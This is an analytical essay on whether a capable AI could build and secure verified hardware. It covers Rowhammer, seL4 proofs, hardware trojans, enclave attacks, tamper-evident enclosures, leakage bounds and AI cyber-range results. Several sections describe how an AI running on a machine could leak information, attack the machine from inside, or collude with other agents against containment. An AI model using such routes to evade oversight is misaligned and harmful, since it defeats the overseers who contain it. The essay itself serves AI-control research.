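*rich domain* mentions another case, in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a clock circuit but instead connected the transistors into a radio. The algorithm found this route by trial and error, without any understanding of radio, so an unlisted route isn't necessarily hard to find.

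None of these cases required new physics, so they do not support the fear that a superintelligence will escape through undiscovered laws, although they do not rule it out. Carroll's argument does not help complete the list of omitted effects, because knowing the laws is much easier than working out what they imply for billions of memory cells under any possible program. The laws that produce Rowhammer, for example, were in textbooks long before 2014.

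The record of surprises also makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because researchers publish attacks that work and journalists report them, while a machine that resists every attack rarely makes the news. These cases show that designers omit important effects, but not how often a careful designer of simple hardware would do so.

Omohundro recognises that leaving physics out of the model is dangerous, because an attacker may be able to influence a layer below the one that a proof describes. For existing memory chips, Omohundro proposes a formal electrical model of Rowhammer and a precise description of every harmful access pattern. AI tools would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

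This would be a real improvement, but even a perfect model of disturbance between neighbouring rows would have left out the effect of shared wires, which Yüksel and colleagues reported a year after Omohundro's proposal. A model of the chip's full electrical behaviour would have included that effect, but would have been far harder to build and to use in proofs.

A superintelligence could probably do much more of this work than human engineers can. It could calculate the behaviour of a simple chip in more detail, choose materials and layouts that make the calculation easier, and search for its own mistakes. But it could not run a test to confirm that the list is complete, because each test checks for an effect that somebody has thought of or measures a quantity that somebody chose.

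Omohundro therefore wants systems that people can update when they learn something new, and that can detect attempts to push them outside the conditions where their models hold. For example, a memory chip that counts row openings, as under the PRAC standard, could stop before the count leaves the range that engineers have tested. Such a counter covers both known and unknown kinds of disturbance, but only those caused by frequent openings.

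## Whether the machine that is built matches the one that was proved secure

Even if a designer could list every physical route that matters, the computer that gets built might still differ from its physical model. Premise 2 of the case for restoration is that a superintelligence can make a useful machine that matches its model, and can keep it that way. The machine and the model can diverge when people write the specification, prove the design correct, manufacture the machine or install it, or years later as parts wear out. AI has recently made the proofs much easier to produce, but it has helped far less with the later stages.

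### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4, the small operating-system core whose confidentiality guarantee Spectre violated, is still the best example of what a proof can achieve. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the first proof took 11 person-years and that the proofs have since grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million. They show that the C code does what its specification says, and that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. On some processors, a further set of tools proves that the compiled program means the same as the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. The proofs cover machines with a single processor core.

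The seL4 project has found no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, so the proofs evidently work. Over the same period, it has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, including code that relies on assumptions about the hardware.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these boundaries. On Arm processors, about 340 lines of low-level code have to be correct, and so do about 1,200 lines that start the system. The caches must work as advertised. Nobody may have tampered with the hardware, and it has to run within its operating conditions. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers say that they know this to be false, because the model has no timing channels. According to Heiser, "all bets are off" if radiation, overclocking or Rowhammer makes the hardware misbehave.

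The specification can also be wrong. Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations are informal. Developers can only prove particular properties, such as confidentiality, and test whether the system behaves as they intended.

Size is another difficulty. Heiser says verification work grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long as seL4's would therefore take about 100 times seL4's 11 person-years, or 1,100. Splitting it into ten independent modules could ideally reduce this to 110 person-years, but real modules depend on one another. A computer that runs a large AI model needs far more software than seL4, so as long as people had to write the proofs, the labor required was a strong reason to doubt premise 2.

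### Adding time and the processor

Researchers are trying to bring timing into the seL4 proofs. Ge (2018) proposed in *Time Protection* that an operating system should separate programs in time as well as in memory. When the processor switches from one program to another, the system clears the caches and prediction circuits inside the core. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, so the time taken to clear them reveals nothing. Caches outside the core are too large to clear at every switch, so the system gives each program its own part.

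This works only if the processor supports it. Heiser and Klein (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that a proof is possible for hardware that meets a suitable contract with the operating system. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, then gave an open-source processor an instruction that clears the vulnerable state and makes each switch take the same time, whatever ran before. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) put these mechanisms into a form that fits the existing seL4 proofs. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reported in July that the proof for the abstract model was still in progress. The proof for the C code comes after it.

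Sison also describes an easily missed leak. One program may write to a shared page of memory that a second program may only read, so information should flow only from the first to the second. But when the second program reads the page, it can push other data out of the cache. The first program can detect this by timing its own memory accesses, and so learn that the page has been read. A software remedy still leaked, and verifying it would have required a model of how the cache chooses what to discard. The researchers now use a cache with hardware support for clearing individual parts. This favours restoration, because a designer who controls the hardware can remove a channel that an operating system can only work around.

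Proofs about software also usually assume that the processor follows its instruction set. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves this for a design whose cores execute instructions out of order to save time. The theorem holds for any number of cores and programs of any length, but it leaves out the caches and treats memory as an ideal component, so it doesn't cover Rowhammer.

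### Proofs that AI has written

AI agents wrote most of Lee and Kang's proof, while the two researchers designed the processor and the initial specifications. In other projects, AI has needed even less help. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent one lemma at a time from Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent could try up to thirty times, with a proof checker reporting errors after each attempt, and it proved every lemma. The Iris proofs are public, so some may have been in the model's training data, but the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean, a different proof language. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves most of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

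Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-TheoremV*, used AI to prove that chip designs match their reference models. The two are often too different to compare directly. A divider circuit, for example, produces its answer a few digits at a time, while the reference model divides in one operation. The AI therefore proposes a series of intermediate models between the circuit and the reference, tests them on random inputs and proves that each model in the series matches the next. A commercial tool failed to finish four of the five arithmetic circuits within 24 hours. The AI proved that all five matched their references. It also found a real bug in a small processor called PicoRV32, where an instruction that should only put memory accesses in order could also erase a register.

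| Work | What AI proved | Extent | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | Lemmas of Iris and of Rust libraries built on it | All 4,257 and all 217 | Whether the lemmas state what people want |
| *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* | Theorems about seL4 | Up to 77.6 per cent of the benchmark | seL4's hardware assumptions |
| Lee and Kang | Most of the proof for an out-of-order multiprocessor | Any number of cores | Caches and physical memory |
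| Cao and colleagues | A circuit that multiplies and adds fractions | 170,923 lines in just under 30 hours | Translation of the design into logic |
| Cao and colleagues | PicoRV32, against the official RISC-V specification | 77,580 lines in 13 hours | Translation of the design into logic |

The longest of these proofs is almost as long as the first seL4 proof, which took 11 person-years. Length somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy and an arithmetic circuit is easier to specify than an operating system. Even so, the labour of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to doubt premise 2.

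The specifications still needed human attention. In Lee and Kang's project, an agent found an error in a specification the researchers had written. But when it extended the instruction-set model, it put certain memory writes in the wrong place, and the researchers had to suggest a better rule.

### What a proof checker can confirm

A superintelligence might write proofs that no person could find or even follow. People could still check them, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to search, but checking one takes only 1,000 small tests. Each test checks whether a line follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A short program can do this, regardless of whether the proof's author was clever or honest.

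The checker also needs a computer to run on. People could use several machines of different makes, all built before the superintelligence existed, and compare the results. A superintelligence might look for a bug in the checker that lets a false proof through, so using more than one checking program would also be wise.

No proof checker can confirm that the proof's assumptions describe the chip. Two chips made from the same design have the same proof file, so the checker gives the same answer for both, even if one has a memory cell that loses its charge too quickly. The seL4 developers advise people worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

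People also have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which used an AI agent for some of the proofs, leaves this to the human reviewer. It can be a large task. For PicoRV32, the processor model has 1,240 lines, but the model of the official specification has 56,482. Cao and colleagues tested the programs that translate chip designs into logic, but did not prove them correct. If one of these programs has a bug, the theorem may be true of a slightly different circuit.

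### Hidden changes in the factory

A factory may build a chip that differs from the design it receives. Some mismatches are accidents, like the defective chips that silently corrupt data at Google and Meta. Others could be deliberate, such as a hardware trojan, which is a hidden change to a circuit that does something harmful when triggered.

Testing rarely finds a well-made trojan. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second needs about 585 years to try them all. A proof that covers all inputs can find such a trojan in the design files if the trojan changes the circuit's outputs, but not one that the factory adds afterwards.

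These additions can be very small. In 2013, researchers described a trojan that changes only the doping of a few transistors, meaning the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. The wiring looks normal. In 2016, another group built a processor with one extra capacitor, which slowly charges when a program repeats an unusual operation. Once the capacitor is full, the program gains complete control of the machine. The effect resembles Rowhammer, but it was built in deliberately.

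The most direct defence is to inspect the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of the finished chips. If a fraction f of the chips contain a trojan, a sample of n misses all of them with probability of about (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, that is about 5 per cent, so the method works well against widespread tampering. But if only one chip in 10,000 has the trojan, the same sample misses it 97 per cent of the time. Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so nobody can inspect the chip they intend to install this way.

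Imaging is slow as well. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres of silicon. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer has about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 100 million pixels a second would take nearly four days per layer, and the chip has more than a dozen layers.

### Tools that corrupt what they build

A harder problem is that a compiler can plant a flaw in the programs it compiles even when the flaw appears in no source code. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler with two hidden changes. The first makes the compiler add a secret password to the program that checks passwords. The second makes it add both changes to any new copy of itself that it compiles. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code, because the existing compiler would keep putting them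 back.

Chip factories have the same problem. Engineers design chips with software, and the machines that print and test them contain older chips. Any of these tools could corrupt the chips it helps make, including those that go into the next generation of tools.

There are good countermeasures for software. The seL4 tools compare the compiled program with the C code, so a flaw planted by the compiler would show up as a difference, unless the comparison tools were corrupt too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes AI-written proofs for a compiler, which could make this kind of check more common. Another method is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and check whether the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. Chips can't be compared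 this exactly because no two are physically identical.

A superintelligence that ran the factory could remove much of this danger for itself. It could keep hostile employees and suppliers away from the production line. It could also image each layer of every chip before adding the next, which would leave the chip intact but greatly slow production. It would know that it had not planted a trojan of its own. But it would have to start with tools and computers that people made, and a flaw in those could distort its inspections. It could reduce this risk by building a second, unrelated set of tools and comparing the chips made with each set.

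People who rely on the factory would gain much less. The AI would protect them from outside saboteurs, but it would be in the position of Thompson's compiler. They could check its proof of the design on their own machines, but the proof would not show whether the factory had followed it. If they looked at images from the AI's microscopes, they would be relying on the AI again. To check the chips independently, they would need their own instruments and probably a chip much simpler than an H100. The same applies to an AI that runs on hardware built by another AI whose aims it does not share.

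### Installation, wear and repair

A correctly made chip can still have the wrong configuration. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 is not enough to get a verified system, because users must also choose a configuration that the proofs cover and set it up correctly. Later additions can also break an assumption of the proofs. Many network cards, for example, write directly to memory, and the seL4 proofs assume that no such device overwrites the kernel. The seL4 developers say that the driver software for these devices must be verified too.

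Chips also change with age. Transistors slow down, and electric current gradually moves the metal in the wires until some of them fail. Suppose a signal takes 95 per cent of the time available for one step of a computation. If the transistors become 6 per cent slower, it takes 0.95 × 1.06, or about 101 per cent, and the chip may begin to make errors. The model that was accurate when the chip was new no longer describes it.

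Engineers estimate the life of a wire with Black's equation:

t = A J⁻ⁿ e^(E/kT)

Here J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A, n and E depend on the wire. With E = 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, a wire at 105 °C lasts about a fifth as long as one at 85 °C. A superintelligence could run its chips cooler and slower, measure their delays regularly and replace them early, none of which requires new science.

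Each replacement part raises the question of fabrication again. At one failure every 18 minutes, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 80 failures a day. If one in ten calls for a new part, someone has to open a machine eight times a day. It is easier to keep a proof current for software. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe keeping the seL4 proof current for almost a decade while the kernel changed. They could rerun the whole proof after a change, whereas a new chip needs a new physical inspection.

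### Attackers who hold the machine

Cloud customers run programs on computers that belong to someone else. To protect these customers, manufacturers offer trusted execution environments, in which the processor encrypts what it stores in memory and can sign a statement that it is running the customer's code. Intel's enclaves were an early kind. *TEE.fail* explains that newer kinds are meant to cover whole GPUs as well.

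In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that these protections can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. Both attacks use a small device placed between the memory and the motherboard. Battering RAM worked on systems with DDR4 memory, and its parts cost about $50. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 systems, with equipment that cost under $1,000 according to CyberInsider. Earlier estimates for this kind of equipment were around $170,000.

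TEE.fail exploits the processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values. The researchers recovered the keys that processors use to sign their statements. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks the corresponding check for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor's protections. The attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

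SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections, so by their definition the products did not fail. But a customer who rents a server from a stranger may care most about this kind of attacker. The encryption was also a compromise. Intel's first enclaves used a stronger scheme, in which the same data did not always encrypt to the same value, but they protected only about 128 megabytes of memory. An AI that designed its own chips could accept the drawbacks of stronger encryption, or put the memory and processor in one sealed package.

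### Enclosures that detect tampering

Some devices already resist tampering by whoever holds them. Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules, small computers that can be wrapped in a fine mesh of wires. If someone cuts the mesh, the module erases its keys. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows afterwards that someone has opened it, which is easier.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a proposal to apply similar methods to AI chips. Dalrymple, who argued that a sealed program cannot learn about the world, describes it in *flexHEG*, a talk given under the name Davidad. Sensors around the chip would detect heat, cutting, impacts and electrical interference. If they found signs of tampering, the chip would destroy the means of recreating its keys, and could then no longer compute or decrypt its memory. A secure processor would block any code that broke the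 current rules, and new rules could arrive through a link that carries data only inwards. The chips would encrypt their connections to each other.

The enclosure would also emit electrical and ultrasonic noise to hide leaks, but noise is a weak substitute for shielding. To reduce a signal-to-noise ratio as much as 100 decibels of shielding does, the noise would have to be ten billion times as strong. Dalrymple argues that people should be able to list every way of extracting information from a device, because everything that leaves a volume has to cross its surface. This argument supports premise 1. However, while he thinks that exploitable software bugs can be eliminated, he calls protection from physical attacks "less clearly possible".

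Petrie instead proposes spreading the protection across the chip, using thousands of small circuits that stop part of it from working without a recent licence. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. If an attacker has to disable all of them, and each attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact, the chance of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. A flaw shared by all the circuits would undo this advantage, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. The proposal targets stolen or smuggled chips and does not stop an authorised chip from leaking.

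Engineers have not yet built most of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes on-chip metering, one of FlexHEG's uses, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. AI may speed up the design work more than the replacement of chips already in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection from well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states, among the open problems. Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence as the standard, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. A determined attacker may still get in under that standard, so it works only if someone inspects the enclosure before the attacker has done serious harm.

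## Whether the defence holds against an equally capable attacker

Premise 3 of the case for restoration is that the safety margins hold against the attacker in scope at a bearable cost. The choice of attacker matters because a tamper-evident case may be enough against a thief but useless against a state that has a month alone with the machine.

If a superintelligence has secured the machine, human criminals, intelligence agencies and today's AI systems are weaker than the defender. An equally capable attacker would be another superintelligence, possibly a copy of the defender. A later AI that understands hardware better than the designer did would be stronger. It also matters whether the attacker is outside the machine or is the AI running on it.

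### What the defender gains by choosing the ground

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the defender and nine that it favours the attacker. He finds no single answer to which side AI will help more.

He first argues that the defender has the advantage of choosing the ground. Armies traditionally assume that an invader needs three times as many soldiers, partly because the defender can dig trenches and put guns on hills. On a computer network, the defender decides which connections exist, which programs run and how much data can pass. A superintelligence with hardware access could also choose the materials and circuits, and leave out any feature it could not analyse. It could finish all this before the machine did any sensitive work.

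Yudkowsky describes the extreme case of this idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by MIRI, the AI-safety institute he co-founded. He argues that if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter if its designer has an IQ of 140 and the attacker has an IQ of 160, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest".

For example, if the only way in is to guess a random 128-bit password, an attacker needs about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average, however clever it is. At a billion billion guesses a second, this takes about five trillion years. Lohn makes the same point about software with a security proof. The proof leaves defenders with the smaller job of protecting its assumptions.

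### Why one omission can be enough

The defender has to deal with every flaw because the attacker needs only one. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed it. Joyce said his team knew which technologies were actually running, which could differ from those the designers had meant to use.

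A simple model shows how much the attacker's ability matters. Suppose a design starts with k exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. If all these searches are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed with probability

P = 1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]ᵏ

The table assumes a defender that finds 90 per cent of flaws. The other figures are also only illustrations.

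| Attacker | Share of flaws it finds | Success if the design has 20 flaws | Success if the design has 1 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Equal | 90% | 85% | 9% |
| Stronger | 100% | 88% | 10% |

An equal attacker usually beats the design with 20 flaws, even though the defender finds nine out of ten flaws. A stronger attacker does only slightly better. Cutting the flaws from 20 to one helps the defender far more than facing an equal attacker instead of a stronger one, and with no flaws the attacker's chance is zero, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Lohn reaches a similar view without a formula. Common wisdom holds that the best attackers eventually get into any target, which implies that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders, but only if many undiscovered flaws remain.

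If the attacker is a copy of the defender, it would tend to overlook the same flaws, which lowers its chance of success. But it could keep searching for years after the design was final and study the machine that the factory actually produced.

A stronger attacker might also know of a class of physical effects that the defender had never considered. For flaws in that class, d would be close to zero. Lohn thinks even a very advanced AI is unlikely to break the mathematical limits on computation and communication, and more likely to find an unexpected way to make the assumptions behind a limit false. So a limit from information theory, like those RAND proposes to rely on, holds against all three levels of attacker, but a claim that a particular wall weakens every signal by 100 decibels might not.

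### When the attacker is already inside

Most of Lohn's arguments concern attackers who break in from outside, and several of those arguments change when the attacker is the AI running on the machine.

| Argument | Side it favours | Attacker outside | AI on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders choose the ground | Defender | Applies | Applies only if someone else designed the machine |
| Attackers have little computing power inside the target | Defender | Applies, since bringing in more risks detection | Fails, since the AI already uses the machine's processors |
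| Attacks take time | Defender | Each stage gives defenders a chance to notice | Weaker, since the AI may run for months |
| Defenders can observe their systems | Defender | Applies | Applies to memory traffic, power and recorded errors |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Attacker | Helps anyone who will accept any victim | Little help, since the AI has one machine to attack |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attacker | Applies | Applies, for example when a door seal has worn out |
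| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attacker | Applies to human organisations | Applies if people must approve each change |

The AI gives up some of an outsider's freedom, but it gains time and computing power, which are usually what an intruder lacks.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports another argument for the attacker, from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely because they get a clear signal of whether an attack has worked. Defenders have no equally clear signal, and a bad repair can shut down the system they are protecting.

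A superintelligence that designed a new machine could avoid some of this difficulty by testing the machine before use, but no test would clearly show that every route was closed.

### Redundant computers and shared causes

Engineers often protect a computation by running it on three computers and accepting any result that at least two of them agree on. Suppose each computer fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ during a task. The vote can go wrong only if at least two fail. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent, the probability is about

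3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

Suppose that 1 per cent of faults have a cause that affects all three computers, such as a power surge or a design error. The probability of a joint failure is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, some 3,000 times higher. Adding two more computers barely helps, because the probability of three independent failures among the five falls to about 10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷, but the shared causes still contribute 10⁻⁸.

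These figures describe accidental faults, but an attacker looks for the shared causes and can ignore the other 99 per cent. If it finds a design error it can trigger at will, the vote fails every time. This is why Yudkowsky qualified his own argument. He thought it much harder to build a system that stays out of strange states when something is selecting for them "in a correlated way" than when they occur only by accident.

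The defender can remove many shared causes by using processors and memory from different manufacturers. Some physical faults already vary between devices. The weak cells that Rowhammer exploits are in different places in different memory modules, so the same pattern of accesses would probably flip different bits in each computer, and the vote would reject the damage. But the three computers still share a specification, and a single device usually counts their votes, so an attacker could corrupt that device instead of the computers.

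Voting also doesn't filter out a harmful answer that the AI chooses deliberately, because three copies of the same deterministic AI given the same inputs will all choose it.

### Why a small leak can do great harm

A strategic sender can spend even a single leaked bit on the most damaging fact. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which lets a designer conclude from a limit on leakage that the harm is limited too:

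- The sender is not strategic. An ordinary billing program meets this condition.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge for both to recognise the same damaging fact as the one worth sending.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is one bit for a yes-or-no fact that is equally likely either way, and about 0.08 bits for one that has a 1 per cent chance of being true.

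A superintelligence that wants to get a message out fails the first condition. The second is hard to guarantee if the receiver is a copy of the sender or had similar training. That leaves the third condition, which engineers can at least try to meet with shielding.

The total leak would have to be well below the entropy of the secret. If a tenth of a bit about an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact gets through, the receiver can guess correctly up to about 68 per cent of the time, instead of 50. With a hundredth of a bit, the limit is about 56 per cent. A machine that leaks 45 bits a year, like the shielded computer in the earlier example, would need about 47 more decibels of shielding to leak only a hundredth of a bit in ten years. Putting one shielded room inside another might achieve this, although so weak a leak would be difficult to measure.

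Schroeder de Witt doubts that reducing capacity can solve the problem, because a useful system always has some capacity left. The objection is strong for the AI's answers, which people want to read, but weaker for radio emissions. Those do no useful work, so a designer can reduce them as far as money and physics allow.

He also expects rising capability to help the two sides unequally. Overseers mainly get better at monitoring and closing channels, while agents get better at coordinating and choosing what to send, so they can do more with the channels that remain open. His argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that a defender can contain an AI merely by matching its intelligence.

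### What AI attackers have achieved

No one can test a superintelligence yet, but current AI systems already attack networks that human experts have secured. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network had weak defences in an earlier AISI test, but this time the institute used stronger ones and did not deliberately include a way in.

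AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

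The test had several limits:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- One of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, and the models needed only to recover one administrator's protected password.
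- A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The lack of responders matters less for restoration than it would for an ordinary company, because a closed world is supposed to be secure even when nobody is watching. The router error supports the attacker's side, since experts reviewed the network's design and it still differed from what they had intended. But Zero Energy used ordinary commercial software that nobody had proved secure. The result is therefore strong evidence that good human practice is not enough against today's best models, but much weaker evidence about a simple machine that has been proved secure.

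Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence in the defender's favour. In tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty ratings are evidently rough, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but it still failed to break some targets.

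Attackers with less advanced AI mostly exploit old mistakes. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of these attacks exploited new weaknesses. A well-designed closed machine should have none of the old ones, so premise 3 is most plausible against such attackers.

However, freely available models are catching up quickly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that they are four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill. Hardware may remain in use for five years or more, so its designer has to plan for attackers much stronger than today's.

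### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI also helps defenders find flaws. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI said that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). The flaws had survived for years and could let a stranger take control of a server (Popular AI, 2026, in *PHP2Shell*). AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

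Many website operators took their sites offline until they could install the repairs. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Even if it had, AI audits gave defenders a chance to act before attackers did. A superintelligence searching its own design for mistakes would hope for the same chance.

The case also shows that defenders must repair a flaw as well as find it. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying bug for two years. Popular AI adds that AI may make it easier to attack servers whose owners have not installed the repairs. A superintelligence would probably act on a known flaw sooner, but it might face a similar delay if the repair required new chips.

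### Why software results apply only indirectly

Neither Zero Energy nor the PHP flaws involved disturbed memory cells, radio emissions or any other physical channel. Success against software is evidence that AI systems can do original security research, which would also help them find physical effects. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they would find them.

Software is unusually easy to practise on. An AI can copy a program, try thousands of attacks at once and learn the results within seconds. Lohn points out that AI systems can generate their own training data by attacking and defending simulated networks. A simulated chip helps in the same way only if the simulation includes the physical effect that the attack exploits. If designers had known to include that effect, they could have added it to the physical model too. To find effects the simulation omits, the AI needs real equipment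 and time to experiment.

An AI with hardware access may have both, at least for some effects. A program that hammers memory can read nearby cells to check which bits flipped, so it gets almost as clear a signal as a software attacker. A program that sends radio signals from a shielded room can't tell whether anyone has received them unless a reply gets in. Current results from software attacks are therefore a better guide to attacks on the computation than to leaks through a wall.

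Physical defences also fail more gradually. A bug in a program may give an attacker complete control, but a thin patch in a shield usually lets through only a little more signal, which the designer can offset with extra shielding. But hardware is harder to repair. Operators could install the PHP updates over the internet once they existed, whereas a flaw in a memory chip may last as long as the chip. Lohn notes that attackers lose less by sharing hardware flaws with each other, because defenders who learn of a flaw may still be unable to fix it.

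### The cost of keeping programs apart

Even margins that would work may be too inefficient to be practical. *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, an essay from the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who shares a resource between several users has to choose between inefficiency and side channels. For example, if you share a bathroom with a housemate, you learn when they shower. Giving one of you the even hours and the other the odd hours prevents this, but sometimes the bathroom will be empty while someone is waiting.

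The same choice arises with a processor. Suppose ten programs share one, their jobs arrive at random, and the jobs need a minute of processing on average. Together they keep the processor busy half the time. If it runs each job as soon as it can, standard queueing theory gives an average of about two minutes from arrival to completion, but an unusually long wait reveals that other programs are busy. If each program instead has a fixed tenth of the processor's time, its waits reveal nothing about the others, but its average job takes about 20 minutes.

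Voting, another protection, requires three computers whose results match exactly. Rhyner and colleagues found that getting exact matches across different chips can add 12 to 61 per cent to the running time. Together these measures would require about 3.4 to 4.8 times as much computing as an unprotected run. A company with one data centre would get only 20 to 30 per cent of the work it could otherwise do, before accounting for shielding or slower chips.

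Redwood Research expects AI companies to face strong pressure in the opposite direction. Human programmers often work on separate virtual computers, which is convenient and secure but less efficient. AI agents could coordinate well enough to share one server, and a company that wanted more speed might let them. That would make it much harder to track what information the agents pass to one another. Agents might also try to speed up the software that keeps programs apart by rewriting it, and each rewrite could introduce new flaws.

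AI could also make some protections less burdensome, because agents can work under detailed permission rules that would annoy people. Redwood Research is unsure how strong the pressure to rewrite security software will be. An AI that controlled its own hardware could choose security over speed, but it would have to give up some work that it or its owners wanted done.

The slowdown is easiest to tolerate in a small machine with a narrow job. A device that only stores keys or approves requests could run at a tenth of its possible speed and still answer in a fraction of a second. At a tenth of the speed, a three-month training run for a large model would take two and a half years.

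## What each view implies for overseeing AI systems with hardware access

What overseers should require depends partly on what they let the AI do with the machines. An AI can have three roles:

- A tenant runs on the machines and submits work to them, as a researcher does on a company's cluster.
- An administrator configures, monitors and repairs them.
- A designer specifies new chips, enclosures or data centres.

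Redwood Research similarly distinguishes AIs that use a company's cluster from AIs that develop its underlying software, such as the program that assigns jobs to servers. It considers even the first arrangement dangerous if many capable AIs conspire against the company, because an ordinary user's permissions may be enough to do great harm. If AIs also rewrite the underlying software, the company has to worry about a large amount of new code that everyone else's security depends on.

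Some AI systems already have an administrator's powers. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives its AI model Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

The table shows what overseers should require in each role, depending on whether restoration is possible.

| Role | Restoration is possible | Possible only within a bound | Not possible |
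|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Independent evidence that the machine matches its physical model | A measured limit on total leakage, low enough for the secrets the AI knows | No dangerous secrets on the machine, no receivers nearby, and no AI whose messages could be catastrophic |
| Administrator | A proof that still holds after every change | New measurements after any change that could raise the limit | The AI proposes changes and people carry them out |
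| Designer | A specification written by people, and inspection by someone else | The same, with safety margins that people set and test | Designs simple enough for people to understand, with other defences behind them |

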